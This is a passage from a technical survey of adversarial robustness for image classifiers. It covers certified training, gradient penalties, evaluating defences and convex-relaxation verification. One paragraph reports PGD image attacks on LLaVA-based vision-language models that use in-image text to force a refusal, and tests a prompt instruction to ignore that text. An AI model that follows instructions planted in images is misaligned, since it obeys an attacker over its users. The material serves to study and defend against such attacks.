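Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, found an exception by replacing the fixed budget with a penalty on distance. With a squared Euclidean penalty, the attack on an image x looks for the image z that maximises

L(θ, z, y) − (γ/2)‖z − x‖²

Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the image changes by at most K times the change in the image. The loss then curves upwards by at most K in any direction, and subtracting the penalty reduces this curvature by γ. If γ is larger than K, the penalized loss is strongly concave, so it has a single maximum, which gradient ascent finds quickly. The same cancellation kept the denoising problem convex despite its weakly convex prior.

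Because the maximiser is unique, the gradient at that point equals the gradient of the penalised maximum. Sinha and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent then approaches a stationary point at the same rate as in ordinary smooth nonconvex training. The outer problem is still nonconvex, so the stationary point need not be a global minimum.

The guarantee covers only short perturbations. At the maximum, the distance moved equals the slope of the loss divided by γ. If the slope there is 0.5 and K is 10, γ must exceed 10, so the attack moves less than 0.05. Over that distance, the gradient cannot change enough to vanish or reverse. The user chooses γ but learns the size of the perturbation only afterwards, and it differs from image to image.

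The certificate also bounds only the average loss. The adversary may move every image, some further than others, as long as the mean of ½‖z − x‖² is at most ρ. The average loss on a given set of test images is then at most γρ plus the average penalised maximum. For example, if γ is 2, ρ is 0.02 and the average penalised maximum is 0.06, the average loss is at most 0.10. A misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, so at most 14% of the images can be misclassified, though the certificate does not identify which ones. A version for images outside the test set adds a statistical error term, which Sinha and colleagues say may be too large for security-critical use.

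The theory does not cover ReLU networks because the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so no finite K exists. For example, with the loss max(z, 0), an image at x = −0.1 and γ = 2, the penalised loss has a local maximum of 0 at −0.1 and a higher one of 0.15 at 0.4. Gradient ascent from the image never moves because the slope there is zero. A larger γ does not help, since gradient ascent still gets stuck for images closer to the kink. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard. They recommend smooth units such as the exponential linear unit, which replaces the flat half of the ReLU with eᶻ − 1.

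In their MNIST experiment, the penalised problem met the strong concavity condition for 98% of the training images. All the methods they compared, including ordinary training, reached at least 99% clean accuracy. Their method matched or beat PGD training against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones. At large attack budgets, γ has to be small, and the method becomes a heuristic like the others.

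### Penalising the input gradient

For a small budget, a straight line approximates the loss near an image well, and the inner maximum has a formula:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖\*

The starred norm is the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. For the max norm, the dual is the sum of the absolute values of the partial derivatives, and for the Euclidean norm, it is the Euclidean length of the gradient. We can therefore add ε‖∇L(x)‖\* to the training loss instead of generating adversarial examples. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) derives the penalty this way and shows that, to first order, it amounts to one-step adversarial training.

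The penalty appears to require differentiating twice, once for the pixels and again for the weights. Finlay and colleagues avoid the second differentiation by computing the loss at the image and at a point 0.001 away in the attack direction, then dividing the difference by 0.001.

With the smoothness constant K from above, the straight-line estimate is off by at most Kε²/2 for Euclidean perturbations, so halving the budget ε cuts this limit to a quarter. Without smoothness, the penalty can be zero even when an attack raises the loss. In the ReLU example, the slope at −0.1 is zero, so the penalty is zero too, but a change of 0.5 raises the loss from 0 to 0.4.

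This may explain why gradient penalties had a poor reputation for years. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) notes that earlier versions were not competitive with multi-step adversarial training, but reports competitive results from a version that trains an ImageNet model in 33 hours on four consumer graphics processors. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) finds that success depends critically on smooth activation functions, which modern vision transformers have. On ImageNet, its gradient penalty reached 52% robust accuracy with 60% of the compute used by the best three-step PGD training, which reached 56%.

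### Testing a defence

Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without the norm and the budget. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on the public leaderboard RobustBench for a max-norm budget of 8/255 scores 75.28%, while another classifier scores 87.28% against a weaker attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.5.

The strength of the attack matters just as much. Mądry and colleagues tried several attacks on their CIFAR-10 network, each with a perturbation budget of 8/255. In a transferred attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different network and applies it to the target.

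| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 87.3 |
| PGD, transferred from an ordinary network | 86.0 |
| PGD, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2 |
| One step | 56.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8 |

Someone who tested only with transferred attacks could have reported a robust accuracy of 86%. Even 45.8% is an upper limit on the true value, because a better attack could lower the measured accuracy.

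AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses, reduces the room for such choices. It combines four attacks with settings fixed in advance, including improved versions of PGD and one attack that uses no gradients. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail. Bartoldson and colleagues note that a 40-step PGD attack typically gives robust accuracies about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does.

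A fixed set of attacks can still miss a weakness specific to one defence, so the tester should also design an attack for that defence. For example, if a defence rounds pixel values before classifying the image, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD makes no progress. An attacker who knows this ignores the rounding when computing the gradient and applies it only when checking the result.

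Rounding is a case of gradient masking, where a defence hides the gradient but the adversarial images still exist. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 also masks the gradient. The predictions do not change, but the probability of the correct class gets so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero. PGD then fails on almost every image until the attacker divides the scores by 1,000. Defensive distillation, a defence from 2015, had a similar effect, and Carlini and Wagner broke it the following year.

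Several signs suggest gradient masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- Transferred attacks succeed more often than direct ones.
- Random search finds adversarial images where PGD finds none.
- Accuracy stays above chance however large the budget is.

The network in the table shows neither of the first two signs. The last sign exposed a defence that its inventors had tested only with the one-step attack. They reported 70% accuracy for changes of up to 0.7 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can achieve that accuracy.

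Many defences against adversarial images failed when tested with new attacks. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting such images. A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine newly published defences and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partly. Adversarial training with PGD has withstood attacks better, though its scores have also fallen as attacks have improved.

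### Where results stand

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the most robust model for each dataset and budget, then the average clean accuracy that robust models lose. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy of best model (%) | Robust accuracy of best model (%) | Average loss against best ordinary model (points) | Average loss against same architecture (points) |
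| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.28 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the better measure of how much adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, because the best ordinary models also have stronger architectures and sometimes more training data. It covers only the 90 robust models for which someone had published the ordinary accuracy of exactly the same architecture. Bunzel matched most of the others to a similar architecture, but at least one match looks wrong. The baseline for the best CIFAR-100 model works out to 95.34%, the figure he uses for the same architecture on CIFAR-10.

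The four best models on the RobustBench leaderboard are all from 2024, and no model listed there is newer. The leaderboard therefore shows no progress in 2025 or 2026, although researchers may simply have stopped submitting models.

Adversarial training also protects against random perturbations. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 models on seven datasets and measured how often random perturbations changed the prediction. In most cases, adversarial training improved this measure more than methods designed to improve it, but it reduced clean accuracy and widened the gap between training and test performance.

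### More data, larger models and longer reasoning

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether scale alone could close the gap on CIFAR-10. They trained hundreds of networks on synthetic images from generative models and fitted the loss under attack with the formula

A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants to fit. More weights shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but E remains. The fit also accounts for the quality of the synthetic images.

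They used the formula to find a better balance between network size and data. Their best network, trained on 500 million samples, reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous record. The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. Their best network used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude.

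People may not do much better than 90% on these images. Three members of the research team correctly labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the network. Assuming they would have labelled all the others correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Some had become unrecognisable, and on 39% of the invalid images the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Three raters from one team are a small sample, but the result suggests that up to about a tenth of the test images are impossible to classify correctly.

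The effect of scale differs for models without adversarial training. Across 36 vision models, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of 3.2 percentage points in the attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a drop of 13.4 points. Larger models also tend to be trained on more data, so the two effects overlap. The attacks were corruptions, masks and style changes, with no limit on perturbation size, so the figures are not comparable with AutoAttack scores.

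Models that answer questions about images can also spend more computation on each answer, for example by reasoning longer. This helps against many text attacks but much less against altered images. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) reported that image attacks on OpenAI's o1-v succeeded 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time at the longest reasoning tested. They proposed that extra computation helps mainly when the model is already somewhat robust.

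They tested this on three versions of LLaVA, an open model that combines an image encoder with a language model. Each image contained a written instruction to refuse to answer, and they used a PGD attack with a budget of 16/255 to try to make the model produce that refusal. In half the tests, the prompt included an instruction to ignore text in the image. The last two columns give the attacker's loss after 300 steps, so higher values mean more robustness.

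| Model | Adversarial training | Average benchmark score under attack | Attacker's loss, plain prompt | Attacker's loss, with instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 1.0 | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE | Image encoder fine-tuned | 20.1 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2 | Encoder pretraining and instruction tuning | 61.5 | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the most robust model. The results are averages of just two runs, but a larger reasoning model, InternVL 3.5, followed the same pattern. Longer reasoning made it little more robust until McDonald and colleagues fine-tuned its image encoder on attacked images. Inference compute therefore seems to supplement adversarial training rather than replace it.

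Successful attacks on Delta2 also looked different. PGD could make the model call a football a cube only by adding something like a cube to the image, whereas noise was enough to make the ordinary LLaVA do so. This resembles the invalid CIFAR-10 images, where fooling a robust network required changing what people see in the image.

### Is the loss of clean accuracy inherent?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the loss can be inherent in the data. In a simple version of their argument, each image has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, each of which is +0.03 or −0.03, depending on the class, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak features reduces the noise to 0.01, so the average identifies the class 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 toward the other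 class reverses the average, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

No classifier can avoid this choice, even with more training data. After the attack, an image from class A with the correct strong feature looks exactly like an unattacked image from class B with the wrong one. The classifier must give both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. Images of the first kind make up 95% of their class and those of the second make up 5%, a ratio of 19 to 1. Each percentage point of clean error can therefore add at most 19 points of robust accuracy, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack.

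The opposing view is that the loss of accuracy comes from training methods and too little data, not from the images themselves. In the example with stripes and a faint brightness offset, a classifier that uses the stripes is perfectly accurate and much harder to fool. More generally, if every pair of images from different classes is more than 2ε apart, their norm balls do not overlap, and some classifier is perfect with and without attack. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues reported in 2020 that the images in CIFAR-10 and several other datasets meet this condition at the usual budgets.

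Results over time partly support the second view. On CIFAR-10, the network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy in 2017, while the best model of 2024 has 93.6% and 75.28% at the same perturbation budget. Both figures could not have risen together if the 2017 network had already been at an unavoidable limit. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of the robust models in Bunzel's survey rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. One robust ImageNet model exceeds its ordinary counterpart by 0.39 points in clean accuracy, but the counterpart used an older training recipe, so this does not show that robustness can be gained without losing clean accuracy.

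Under attack, a classifier gets some images wrong that it would have misclassified anyway, and others only because the attacker changed them. The best CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 24.7% of images under attack, with 6.4% in the first group and 18.3% in the second. Training can weigh one kind of error against the other. TRADES, a training method from 2019 that Bartoldson and colleagues also use, adds the ordinary loss to a multiple of the largest difference between the predictions for the clean and the attacked image. Raising the multiple favours stability over clean accuracy. The existence of this setting shows that current methods face a trade-off, but not that every method must.

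The invalid images complicate the argument from separated classes. Even if the photographs in a dataset are far apart, there can be images within 8/255 of a photograph of a horse that people would call a dog. The robust accuracy score requires the label "horse" for such an image, so no classifier can both satisfy the test and agree with people. Part of the conflict therefore comes from the choice of budget. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, invalid images make up about 7% of the test set, compared with the 25% that the best model gets wrong under attack.

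## Proving a trained network robust by convex relaxation

A failed attack does not rule out a better one, but a proof can. For one image x and one perturbation budget ε, the question is whether any input within the budget changes the network's decision. A classifier computes a score for every class and picks the highest, so the decision is safe as long as the correct class y outscores every other class i. For each i, a verifier needs the sign of

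min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ f_y(x + δ) − f_i(x + δ) ]

The expression in brackets is the margin. An attack evaluates it at particular inputs, which gives an upper bound on the smallest margin. Proving robustness requires a positive lower bound on the smallest margin.

### Why the exact minimum is hard to compute

Most verifiers handle ReLU networks, whose hidden units compute relu(z) = max(z, 0). Once the sign of z is known for every unit, the network is a linear function of the image, and a linear program finds the smallest margin. Units whose z changes sign within the norm ball are called unstable. With n unstable units, there are up to 2ⁿ sign patterns, each requiring its own linear program, so 50 unstable units could require about 10¹⁵ linear programs.

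No known algorithm avoids this kind of growth on every network, because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, an NP-complete logic problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test problems built from random formulas with clauses such as "a or b or not c", where each variable is 0 or 1. One way to encode this clause is relu(c − a − b), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For each variable x, the term x − relu(2x − 1) penalises fractional values, since it is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. For inputs between 0 and 1, the sum of all these terms can reach zero only if some assignment makes every clause true. An exact verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

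In practice, Reluplex, an early exact verifier, can take several hours to verify a single input to a network with 300 hidden units, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*.

### Four relaxations of the same network

If we treat the output of every hidden unit as an extra unknown, the only nonconvex constraints are the equations y = relu(z), whose graph has a bend. A relaxation replaces each graph with a convex set that contains it. The minimum over this larger set cannot be higher than the true minimum, so a positive minimum is still a valid proof, just as relaxations give valid lower bounds in pose problems. A negative one is inconclusive, because it may occur at a combination of values that no image produces.

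Interval bounds store only a lower and an upper limit for each unit. To get the lower limit of a weighted sum, the verifier takes the lower limit of every term with a positive weight and the upper limit of every term with a negative weight. For example, relu(x) + relu(−x) equals the absolute value of x, so its true range is 0 to 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. Interval bounds limit each ReLU to between 0 and 1 and therefore the sum to between 0 and 2, although a sum of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

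The triangle relaxation keeps the connection to x. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, it requires

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These three lines enclose a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph. In the example, relu(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These upper bounds add up to 1 for every x, and neither ReLU can be negative, so the relaxation gives the exact range, 0 to 1.

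Finding the limits of every hidden unit by linear programming can require solving millions of linear programs. Linear bound propagation is much faster because it keeps only one line above each ReLU and one below. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, and the lower line is αz for any α from 0 to 1. The method starts from the margin and works back layer by layer, replacing each unit with one of its lines, until only a linear function of the image is left. The signs of that function's weights then determine the worst image in the ball.

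The choice of α affects how tight the lower bound is. In the example, the bound is (α₁ − α₂)x, which gives the exact minimum of 0 if the two slopes are equal, but −1 if they are 1 and 0. Since every choice gives a valid bound, verifiers can tighten the bound by gradient ascent on the slopes.

Semidefinite relaxation writes the ReLU y = max(0, z) as the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0, then replaces the products with entries of a positive semidefinite matrix. This can capture relations between units that the triangle relaxation misses, but the matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) uses a related kind of convex constraint, and its test networks include one with about 1.05 million weights.

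A second example further distinguishes the methods. The larger of two numbers x₁ and x₂ is x₂ + relu(x₁ − x₂). The table gives each method's upper bound on this expression when both numbers lie between 0 and 1.

| Method | relu(x) + relu(−x) | Larger of x₁ and x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True maximum | 1 | 1 |
| Interval | 2 | 2 |
| Triangle | 1 | 1.5 |
| Linear propagation | 1 | 1.5 |
| Semidefinite | 1 | 1.21 |

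Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, cites a proof that semidefinite relaxation is tight for a single-layer network. The figure of 1.21 shows that this is not true of every network with one hidden layer and a max-norm budget.

### The single-neuron barrier

The triangle relaxation fails on the second example because it relaxes relu(x₁ − x₂) without accounting for x₂. Rewriting the network does not help. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a proof by Baader and colleagues that the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs.

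Salman and colleagues proved that a large family of methods, including those that solve the dual problem, cannot do better than the best relaxation of each unit on its own. For ReLU networks, this best relaxation is the triangle relaxation with the tightest bounds it can compute for every unit. They then tested whether reaching this optimum would help in practice, in experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster.

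The table covers networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each, trained on MNIST digits. It gives the percentage of test images that each method counts as wrong or possibly wrong under attack. PGD, the gradient attack from the previous section, gives a lower bound on the true percentage, and the two relaxations give upper bounds. The exact solver gives a range where it could not decide some images within its limit of one hour per problem.

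| Training | Budget | PGD | Exact solver | Best triangle relaxation | Fast linear method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37 | 20.43–48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25–34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| On relaxed bounds | 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |
| On relaxed bounds | 0.3 | 57.29 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 |

For the adversarially trained network, the best relaxation overstates the error by at least 27 percentage points, a gap that a faster or more accurate linear programming solver could not reduce. The gap is only 2.8 points for the network trained on relaxed bounds with the same budget, so the looseness of a relaxation depends heavily on how the network was trained.

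Salman and colleagues also compared the largest budget that each method could certify with the smallest budget at which a PGD attack succeeded. On MNIST, the attack budget was 1.5 to 5 times the certified budget for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times. These comparisons used only ten images from each dataset.

### Relaxing a whole layer at once

A multi-neuron relaxation adds constraints that link several units. For a network that computes the larger of two numbers, it can include relu(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which lowers the upper bound from 1.5 to the exact value of 1. Mao and colleagues proved that such a relaxation would not always be exact, even if it used the smallest possible convex set for every layer.

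Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

- u₁ = relu(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
- u₂ = relu(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

and the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, using two ReLUs for each absolute value. If u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so the output is at least 1. If one of them is zero, its own term contributes 1. The true minimum is therefore 1.

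The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). Any convex set containing both points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output is 0. No input produces this midpoint, but the constraints on later layers cannot exclude it. Even the best layer-by-layer relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of 0.

Multiplying the output by 1,000 raises the error from 1 to 1,000. Mao and colleagues show that for any convex polytope of inputs and any size of error, there is a network for which even the best layerwise relaxation has at least that much error.

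Relaxing several layers together removes the problem only if the relaxation covers every layer of the network. Even if it can handle any consecutive 90% of the layers as a unit, an adversary can insert so many layers that pass their input on unchanged that no group of that size contains both halves of the original example. Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier, and it also applies to networks with sigmoid or tanh units. The theorem proves that such networks exist, not that trained networks usually resemble them.

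Mao and colleagues also found two ways to make the best layerwise relaxation exact. One is to add layers that clip the network's output to its true range, which leaves the output unchanged but keeps the relaxation within that range. This is impractical because it requires knowing the exact range in advance, but it shows that every continuous piecewise linear function has some network for which the relaxation is exact. If each unit is relaxed separately, no such network exists even for the function that returns the larger of two numbers.

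The other way is to split the inputs into convex pieces, chosen so that each piece remains a convex polytope after every layer. The relaxation is then exact on each piece, and the lowest result is the true minimum. The number of pieces can be very large.

### Branch and bound

Practical verifiers split the problem step by step, discarding each part as soon as they have proved it safe. Branch and bound did the same for intervals of depth in geometric fitting. For a ReLU network, the algorithm:

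1. Computes a lower bound on the margin with a relaxation.
2. Stops with a proof if the bound is positive, or with a counterexample if an attack succeeds.
3. Otherwise picks an unstable unit and makes two smaller problems, one with z ≤ 0 and one with z ≥ 0.
4. Repeats these steps on each smaller problem.

Each split makes one ReLU linear, so that unit no longer needs relaxing. In the two-input example, the first lower bound is 0. Splitting on u₁ gives a bound of 1 where u₁ is inactive and 0.5 where it is active. Splitting the active part on u₂ gives a bound of 1 on both sides, which is the exact minimum. A single split would have been enough to prove that the output always exceeds 0.4.

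When no unstable units are left, the network is linear and the bound is exact, so the method always finds the answer given enough time. In the worst case it needs 2ⁿ subproblems. Mao and colleagues show that a multi-neuron relaxation never needs more pieces than a single-neuron one, and in one example needs exponentially fewer. However, each multi-neuron bound takes longer to compute.

In the main track of the July 2026 verification competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving the stated property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. It combines linear bound propagation, optimised slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 solved problems. Its creators had the AI tool Claude Code write it over two months.

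SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline, used PGD and linear bounds without branch and bound. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but completed only 544 proofs. It also ran without a graphics processor, so the lack of branching may not explain the whole shortfall in proofs.

The problems vary widely in size, and many have nothing to do with vision.

| Task | Weights in each network | Problems |
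| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 200 |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 |

The number of weights alone is a poor measure of difficulty. Some problems for VGG-16, by far the largest network here, allow changes to only one pixel. The transformers are tiny, but their attention layers contain products and exponentials, which are harder to relax than ReLUs, and their perturbation budget is only 1/255. The 94% is also not a success rate on ordinary images, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 and transformer problems, had removed images that a basic linear method could already verify.

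### Training on the bounds

A network is much easier to verify if it is trained for verification. Certified training uses a relaxation to compute a lower bound on every margin, then applies the usual loss to these bounds. This gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss within the perturbation budget, whereas adversarial training uses a lower bound found by PGD. The true worst-case loss cannot exceed the upper bound, so reducing the bound far enough must also reduce the true loss.

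Interval bounds are the loosest of the four relaxations but have worked best in training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to their relative smoothness and continuity. A tighter bound can jump when the weights change slightly. For example, one common version of linear propagation chooses the lower line that minimizes the relaxed area. For a unit with z between −1 and 1.01, that line is y = z, which gives a lower limit of −1. If the upper limit of z falls to 0.99, the line switches to y = 0 and the lower limit jumps to 0. The interval bound gives a lower limit of 0 in both cases, so gradient descent does not encounter a jump.

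Training also changes the network until the loose bounds fit it better. This restricts the weights and lowers clean accuracy, so newer methods mix both kinds of loss. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises

t · (loss on interval bounds) + (1 − t) · (loss under PGD)

with t between 0 and 1. Another method, SABR, computes interval bounds for only a small box around an adversarial image instead of the whole norm ball. The resulting networks usually need branch and bound for their proofs, because interval bounds alone are too loose for them.

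The setting of t determines how much clean accuracy the network loses in exchange for provable robustness, so comparing two methods at one setting each can be misleading. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched automatically for the best trade-offs of each method. They found that many published results were poorly tuned and that recent progress was smaller than claimed, especially for large budgets. SABR was generally better when clean accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

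### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP, which they describe as state of the art. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels. Each network has seven layers, and the wide versions have more units per layer. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. All figures are percentages, and the last column shows the share of images on which the verifier ran out of time.

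| Dataset and max-norm budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

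Undecided images count as failures in certified accuracy, so the wide network at 2/255 could be robust on as many as 74.6% of the images. Its lower certified accuracy therefore does not prove that it is less robust than the standard network.

At 8/255, the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. The best certified accuracy in the table is 35.49%, about 40 points lower. Branch and bound left only 1.34% of the images undecided for the certified network, so its true robust accuracy lies between 35.49% and 36.83%. Almost all of the gap is therefore due to the network's lower robustness, and a better verifier could raise its certified accuracy by at most 1.34 points.

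The true robust accuracy of the adversarially trained model is much less certain. AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on it, and De Palma notes that verifiers fail to certify such networks in a reasonable time. The two models also differ in size and training data. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that, for any single network, accuracy under AutoAttack cannot be lower than certified accuracy.

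De Palma tries to combine the strengths of adversarial and certified training. He first trains a teacher network adversarially, then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the teacher's internal features while minimising a certified loss. This improved the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, and the second network had much higher certified accuracy than its teacher. De Palma still describes the gap between certified and empirical robustness as "ever-present".

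### What a proof does not cover

A proof for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel does not cover a photograph taken from one step to the left, because moving the camera can change many pixels by far more. Verifiers can handle camera motion given a description of the set of resulting images, but these sets are still small. One competition benchmark allows movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees. For changes measured in the Euclidean norm, certificates based on Lipschitz constants or added noise are usually more effective than convex relaxation.

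Most verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but networks run with rounded numbers. If a verifier proves that a margin is at least 0.000001 and rounding can shift the score by 0.00001, the deployed network might still change its decision. Verifiers can also round their own bounds incorrectly. The 2026 competition checked every counterexample by running the network in one fixed software environment. This makes the verdict reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline case could come out differently in another environment.

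Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, returned 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, and α,β-CROWN returned one. The organisers include problems with known answers to expose such errors, and they eventually want verifiers to output proofs that other software can check.

Certified accuracy is measured on test images, so each new camera image needs its own proof. A proof that takes 1,000 seconds is too slow for a moving car. A certificate computed at run time shows that the predicted label stays the same under any perturbation within the budget, but the label may still be wrong.

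Finally, a proof may cover the wrong property. One competition benchmark for object detection requires at least one box to keep identifying the original object with enough confidence. A detector could meet this requirement under every allowed perturbation and still report a pedestrian where there is none.

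## Limiting a network's sensitivity by its architecture or by added noise

Convex relaxation analyses how a trained network behaves around each image, which can take many minutes. Two other methods limit the network's sensitivity in advance, and neither requires solving a convex problem to produce a certificate. A Lipschitz network consists of layers that cannot magnify a change in their input, while randomised smoothing takes a vote among the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the image.

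### The certified radius of a Lipschitz network

Suppose a classifier's scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the Euclidean norm, and the two highest scores for an image are 0.5 apart. To change the label, an attacker must close that gap. The shortest way is to lower the highest score by 0.25 and raise the second by 0.25, which moves the vector of scores by √(0.25² + 0.25²), or 0.35. Because the network cannot magnify a change, the image must move by at least 0.35 too. In general, the certified radius is

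margin/(√2·L)

where the margin is the gap between the top two scores and L is the Lipschitz constant. For max-norm perturbations, with L measured in the max norm, the divisor is 2L. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that this certificate takes only one forward pass.

The certificate is valid for any weights that satisfy the Lipschitz bound, even if training did not reach a global minimum. A poor minimum can lead to small margins and therefore small certified radii.

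### Why multiplying layer constants is not enough

An ordinary network of convolutions and ReLUs also has a Lipschitz constant, but computing it exactly is NP-hard. The simple limit from the first section, the product of the layers' constants, is usually far too large. It is exact only if every layer stretches most in the direction that the layer before it stretched most. For example, suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next does the reverse. The pair returns the input unchanged, so its true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. For ten such pairs, the product is about a million, and the certified radius for a margin of 0.5 would be only 0.0000003.

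A tighter estimate would not help much, because ordinary networks really are sensitive. Brau and colleagues measured the margin around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network's margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, which implies a Lipschitz constant of at least about 100. A Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

### Orthogonal layers and norm-preserving activations

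Orthogonal matrices, such as rotations and reflections, leave the length of every vector unchanged. A chain of them has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which equals the bound obtained by multiplying their individual Lipschitz constants.

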